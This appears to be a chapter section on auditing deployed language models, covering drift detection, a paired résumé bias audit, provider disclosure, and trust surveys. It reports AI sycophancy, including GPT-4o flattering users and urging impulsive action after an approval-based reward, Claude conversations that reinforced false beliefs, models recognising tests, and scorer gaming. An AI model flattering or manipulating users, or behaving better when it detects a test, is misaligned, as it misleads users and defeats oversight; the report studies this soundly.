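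*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports that GPT-3.5's preference for saving women in imagined traffic accidents weakened across versions. It fell from 0.5 in the March 2023 version to 0.2 in the January 2024 version, where zero means no preference.

The election study cost about $33,000, not counting free credits. A check that costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices can show when a full test is worth running. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes this check, which sends a model the single letter "x" every hour and records the probabilities the model assigns to the next piece of text. These vary a little between calls, partly because the provider processes many customers' requests together, so the researchers compare averages over successive 24-hour windows.

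Researchers monitored 189 model services for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 services from OpenAI. Their method cannot show what changed or whether the change affected fairness. It works only where the provider returns probabilities, and 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace returned them.

### A paired test with repeated runs

Suppose a company uses a rented model to decide whom to interview. It makes two copies of each of 400 résumés, identical except that one has a woman's name and the other a man's. It should use many names, because a single name can suggest age or class as well as sex. In Facchini's data, leaving out one name changed some origin effects by up to 0.19, almost twice the change in GPT-4.1's elite premium.

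The company sends the copies through the same host, instructions and settings as real applications because *Relative Bias* (2025) found that the same model can behave differently in different deployments. It records the date, settings, exact prompt, requested model name and returned version name for every call.

During the audit week in March, the company runs the whole set five times over several days. The invented figures below are the men's interview rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

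| | Five runs | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3.0, 4.5, 3.5, 5.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.79 |
| September | 7.5, 6.0, 8.0, 6.5, 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.79 |

An auditor who had run the set only once on each of two days in March might have found a gap of 3.0 points and then 5.0, and reported that it was growing, although nothing had changed. From the March runs, the company can calculate that if the model stays the same, a single new run should show a gap between about 1.6 and 6.4 points 95% of the time.

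It then runs the set once a month, and also after any retirement notice, redirect, new version name or alarm from a probability check. In September the monthly run gives 6.5 points. This is just outside the range and could still be a false alarm, so the company runs the set five more times. The average has risen by 3.0 points, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.79²/5 + 0.79²/5) = 0.50

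The gap rose by six standard errors, far more than run-to-run variation would explain, so the March audit has expired. If the company had declared a limit of five points, the new gap would also be a departure.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), studies of drift in language models tend not to state how small a change they could detect. Here the smallest detectable change is about 1.2 points, a figure that applies only to these résumés and names. To conclude that the model now treats women in general differently, the company would have to analyse the results by name, as Facchini did. Monthly checks will also produce occasional false alarms, which sequential tests can limit.

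Spreading the runs over several days matters because some models vary within hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite premium rose from 0.27 in the first half of one of Facchini's tests to 0.42 in the second.

### What fixed prompts miss

Using the same 400 résumés each time makes March's results comparable with September's, but real applications change. If the company starts hiring nurses as well as programmers, or applicants begin sending much longer letters, the test results could keep showing a gap of four points while the gap among real applicants grew. In Facchini's data, the premium varied with the pitch by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 in most models.

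*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no measurable bias in the models it tested on a short, tightly constrained task. It notes that the same model families show bias elsewhere, including in recruitment, and treats its result as a finding about the task rather than the models.

Audit results also depend on the form of the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models and found that the advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. The models also recognised obvious tests nearly every time, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real applicants.

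The company can reduce these problems by adding a second test set, refreshed every few months with recent applications whose names have been replaced. It should run both sets on the same day. If the old set still shows a gap of four points and the new one shows nine, the difference comes from the applications, not from a change in the model. *GPF-LiveNews* (2026) uses fresh news text in a similar way and treats the scores as a signal for people to investigate, not as a final judgement of bias.

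### What providers would have to disclose

Facchini read the public documents of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's models. The companies' stated notice periods before retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice for generally available models, but each gave about three for the model in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case.

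To let customers know when an audit no longer applies, a provider would need to include a code in each response that changes whenever the provider alters the model, the filters or the default settings. The provider would also have to publish a dated list of those changes and keep the old model available long enough for customers to test it alongside the new one.

Providers sometimes have to act quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025, which is a good argument against requiring advance notice of every change. They could still publish a dated entry afterwards so that auditors know which results to discard. But when Chauvin and colleagues asked about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

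A company that downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own computers decides when the model changes, so it does not have to depend on disclosure. It does not have that control if it rents the same model from a host, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected models with public weights.

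## Public trust and user approval

A company can detect changes in a language model by sending it fixed prompts, but it has to ask people or observe their behavior to learn whether they still trust the model. These two ways of measuring trust can give different results. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that test users seemed to like, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and encouraged harmful impulses.

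### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is what people believe about a system, reliance is how far they act on it, and trustworthiness is whether it merits that belief. Each can change while the other two stay the same. Suppose a hospital uses a model that recommends which patients a nurse should see first:

| What happens | Nurses who say they trust it | Recommendations they follow | Recommendations that are right |
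|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Newspapers report on a faulty model at another hospital, but the nurses are too busy to check more cases themselves | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Or: the hospital starts to require a written reason for every override | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Or: a new illness makes the model less accurate, and nobody notices | 70% | 80% | 75% |

Monitoring accuracy would detect only the last of these changes. Trustworthiness also depends on fairness, legality and the system's purpose.

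People rarely see a model's accuracy figures, so they have to judge it by other things, such as who runs it. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a survey report from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, provides some evidence for this. In one experiment, 4,947 people repeatedly chose between two imaginary schemes for sharing personal data. The organisations that shared and received the data accounted for over 70% of their preferences, the safeguards for 15% and the purpose for 12%. The experiment was about data sharing rather than AI, and participants could not reject both schemes, but it suggests that people might trust the same model more if the National Health Service ran it than if a technology company did.

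### Six signals and the people they miss

| Signal | What it records | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys | Stated trust | People who do not respond, and those offline if the survey is online |
| Complaints | Dissatisfaction strong enough to act on | People who do not know a model was involved, or who expect nothing to come of complaining |
| Appeals | Disagreement with a decision | People without time, money or advice, and those who gained from an error |
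| Opt-outs | Refusal to take part | People who do not know they can refuse, or who need the service too much |
| Staff overrides | Reliance by staff | The people the decisions are about |
| In-product ratings | Approval of a single answer | Users who never rate, users who have left, and other people the answer affects |

Only the first of these is a direct measure of trust, as the others record behaviour that can have several causes. For example, New York City received two complaints about hiring tools, a number that reflected the difficulty of complaining more than how job applicants felt. In Cook County, valuations have favoured owners of expensive homes, but these owners appeal more often, so a count of appeals would wrongly suggest that the county treats them worst.

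Overrides are also ambiguous. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right, and staff reverse 100 of them. If they reverse exactly the 100 wrong ones, every final decision is right. If they choose at random, they reverse about 90 right ones and 10 wrong ones, and the number of right decisions is

900 − 90 + 10 = 820

which is worse than if they had left the model alone. The override rate is 10% in both cases. To tell them apart, the hospital needs outcome labels, so that it can calculate separately how many errors the staff caught and how many good recommendations they rejected.

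Companies can collect ratings and usage logs cheaply, while asking people what they think costs money and takes up respondents' time. Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easiest to find. Rao and colleagues list several gaps consistent with this effect, including a lack of information about who a system's users are.

### The UK's survey of attitudes to data and AI

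The UK government has commissioned one of the longer series of surveys on this subject. The research company Savanta carried out four waves, in late 2021 and the summers of 2022, 2023 and 2024. For each wave, a commercial supplier recruited 4,200 to 5,000 adults online. Quotas and weights were used to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity, region and social grade. In each wave, Savanta also telephoned about 200 people who rarely use digital services.

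In the main trust question, respondents say how far they trust various organisations "to act in your best interest". Trust in the NHS fell from 89% in the first two waves to 85% in the last two. In 2024, trust in academic researchers was 76%, much as before, and trust in social media companies was 33%. Trust in the government rose from 31% in 2023 to 38% in 2024. That rise is about seven standard errors, so chance does not explain it. A change of government might, because the 2024 interviews began less than two weeks after a general election brought a different party to power.

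The telephone interviews give a rough idea of what an online survey misses. Only 42% of the people reached by telephone trusted academic researchers, and 6% trusted social media companies. In 2024, trust in the government fell by five points among telephone respondents but rose among online respondents, although the telephone sample is so small that the fall could be due to chance. People may also answer differently when an interviewer reads out the question.

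Changes in question wording can make survey waves hard to compare. According to UKAuthority, a news site on public sector technology, 14% of people in the 2023 wave expected AI to have a positive impact on society, 25% expected a negative one and 58% were neutral. In 2024 the figures were 43%, 33% and about 20%. DSIT had revised the question between the two waves, and the change in wording, or in how DSIT grouped the answers, probably accounts for much of the difference.

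The share of adults who used a chatbot at least monthly for personal purposes grew from 34% in 2023 to 40% in 2024. Yet when asked for one word about AI in 2024, survey respondents most often answered "scary", followed by "worried".

There seems to be no fifth wave. The government's latest figures come from a different survey, which DSIT (2026) published in July.

| | Fourth wave of the tracker | Public Engagement Survey |
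|---|---|---|
| Interviews | July and August 2024 | November 2025 to March 2026 |
| Sample | 4,947 adults recruited online and 200 by telephone | 30,698 people aged 16 or over at randomly chosen addresses, online or on paper |
| Agree that collecting and analysing data is good for society | 44% (online) | 64% |
| Trust the government to keep data safe | 48% (online) | 60% (for government departments) |

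These differences do not establish a trend, because both the sampling and some of the wording changed. For example, the scale for AI's impact on society used to run from 0 to 10, with 5 in the middle, but now runs from 1 to 10, so respondents can't choose a neutral number. DSIT describes this as the survey's first year and plans to compare results over time once there are more editions.

Sampling random addresses is better than using a pool of online volunteers, and the paper forms bring in some people who are offline. But only about 21% of adults in the sampled households took part. If people who distrust the government are less likely to answer its letters, the results overstate trust.

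### What a national survey can reveal about one system

Suppose 1% of adults have used a particular benefits chatbot, and after a scandal the share of those users who trust the government falls from 60% to 30%. National trust falls by

1% × 30 points = 0.3 points

With samples the size of the tracker's, a change between two waves has to exceed about two points to be distinguishable from chance. With two samples of 30,698, the threshold is still at least 0.8 points, so neither survey would detect the collapse.

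The questions are also too general, because they cover trust in organisations and the effects of AI on society or on areas such as health care. A person may not know that a system has handled their case. In 2024, 53% of adults thought that public services used AI at least sometimes, and 23% did not know.

National figures are more useful as a comparison. The council that runs the chatbot could ask its own users the tracker's question every summer. If users' trust in the government fell by eight points in a year when the national figure fell by seven, the chatbot would probably not be the main cause. Liu used the same kind of subtraction to separate the effect of Cook County's new valuation model from that of the housing market.

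A survey on a narrower topic can be more relevant to a single service. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* describes three survey waves between July 2025 and May 2026, the last with 1,279 people. The questions cover confidence in the security of health data, support for how the NHS uses the data, and whether people understand that they can opt out. The last question helps to interpret the number of opt-outs, because a low number is little evidence of trust if most people have never heard of the option.

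### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI explained what went wrong in two posts, a short one titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a fuller one on 2 May titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

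To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

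A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The total reward for an answer is

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

where w is the weight on approval. A user shares a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With w = 0.2, the honest answer gets 0.74 and the flattering one 0.58, so training favours honesty. With w = 0.5, the scores are 0.65 and 0.70, and training favours flattery. Nobody has told the model to flatter, and every thumbs-up is genuine.

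Before the launch, most of the evidence was favourable. The model did well in offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, had some doubts. Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' doubts and launched the new version.

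The company completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI did have a declared goal, since its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But it had no measurement of sycophancy and no limit that would have blocked the launch. The approval figures could not replace these, because user approval had helped push the model toward sycophancy.

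User feedback helped expose the fault after the release, so OpenAI still has reason to use it. The company has not said which feedback was decisive. People who rate a single answer may respond to how pleasant it is, while those who complain after a weekend of use may respond to a pattern across answers.

### The checks OpenAI added

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

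These measures address the failure OpenAI described, but outsiders have only the company's own account of it. OpenAI did not publish the A/B test results or the testers' comments. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that the problem affected the whole industry. They read the research as suggesting that targeted changes might bring small improvements, but that a full solution would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

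In its first post, OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead of immediate reactions. That should help when people later regret advice they liked at the time, but not everyone comes to regret such advice.

### A year of ratings for Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. Software rated each conversation for the risk that it would distort the user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Each kind of severe risk appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

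In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average. The researchers also found about 50 people who had sent messages that Claude drafted, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A rating given when the draft appeared would not have reflected this regret, but a later one might have. However, most of the people who had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs with Claude's encouragement kept believing them, and would probably have stayed satisfied in the long term.

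The work by Sharma and colleagues comes close to a longitudinal study of trust in a deployed system, because the rated conversations run from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk seemed to rise over that year, particularly after May 2025. However, Sharma and colleagues measured approval and behaviour and did not ask users whether they trusted Claude. They list growing trust and a change in who gives ratings as possible causes of the rise.

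The second explanation could produce a sizeable trend without any change in how Claude or its users behave. Suppose 5% of rated conversations about personal matters carry such a risk, compared with 0.5% of the others. If personal matters grow from a tenth to a fifth of rated conversations, the overall share rises from

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.95%

to 1.4%. Comparing ratings within each topic would remove this effect, but the people who give ratings could still differ from those who don't.

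### Is sycophancy now tracked after release?

OpenAI has measured sycophancy on real traffic at least once. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports two comparisons with GPT-4o. On a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o 0.145, a reduction of 64%. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but the A/B test figures are preliminary and come from around the time of the launch. They also give only the relative change, so readers cannot tell how common sycophancy still was.

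OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. If the same scorer produced the test results, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the scorer. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Participants in NIST's workshops also raised this problem.

In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on the model. It built them from difficult cases, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that it keeps monitoring categories of disallowed content after launch, but it is unclear whether these include sycophancy. The public evidence is therefore stronger for a check at launch than for continuous monitoring.

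GPT-5 also showed that approval can fall when a model gets closer to its goal. Many users protested when it replaced the models they were used to. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that even people without delusions can form strong bonds with a model, and that companies should give several months' notice before removing one. Part of the anger was therefore about the sudden removal, so the protest was not simply a demand for flattery.

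### Should trust be a target?

It is reasonable to want more trust, because people who distrust a good system lose its benefits, as when somebody ignores a correct medical warning. The Tony Blair Institute, which surveyed 3,727 UK adults in 2025, calls improving public attitudes towards AI urgent, because the government will otherwise struggle to carry out its plans. It pairs this with building systems that deserve trust.

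An organisation can meet a target for trust alone without deserving that trust, for example by advertising, hiding errors or making its chatbot more agreeable. The UK government described its own aim more carefully in the foreword to the third wave of DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, where it called for "justified trust".

One way to put this into practice is to check people's trust in much the same way as a model's calibration. The operator asks users how many of 100 answers they expect to be right, audits a sample of answers, and calculates

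trust gap = accuracy users expect − actual accuracy

If users expect a model to be 95% accurate and it is only 85% accurate, they trust it ten points too much. The operator can improve the model or show users where it fails. Showing users where it fails lowers their trust, so an operator with a target for trust would count this as a failure, even though it would help users. If users expect only 70% accuracy, the operator has good reason to publish the model's results and try to raise trust.

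Equal trust across groups is also the wrong aim unless the system serves them equally well. In the earlier example of a hidden fairness gap, the model was 92% accurate for group A and 82% accurate for group B. If both groups expect 90% accuracy, group A underestimates the model by two percentage points and group B overestimates it by eight. A campaign to reassure group B would increase that overestimate.

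The trust gap covers only beliefs about accuracy, so it would miss objections to a system's purpose, such as the one Amsterdam's Participation Council raised.

A fall in trust is a reason to investigate, like a drift alarm, and the cause may be a fault, a news story or a justified objection. A rise in trust is also a reason to investigate if the system has not improved. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have asked why users liked the new version, and treated higher approval as a warning if its answers were no more correct or useful than before.
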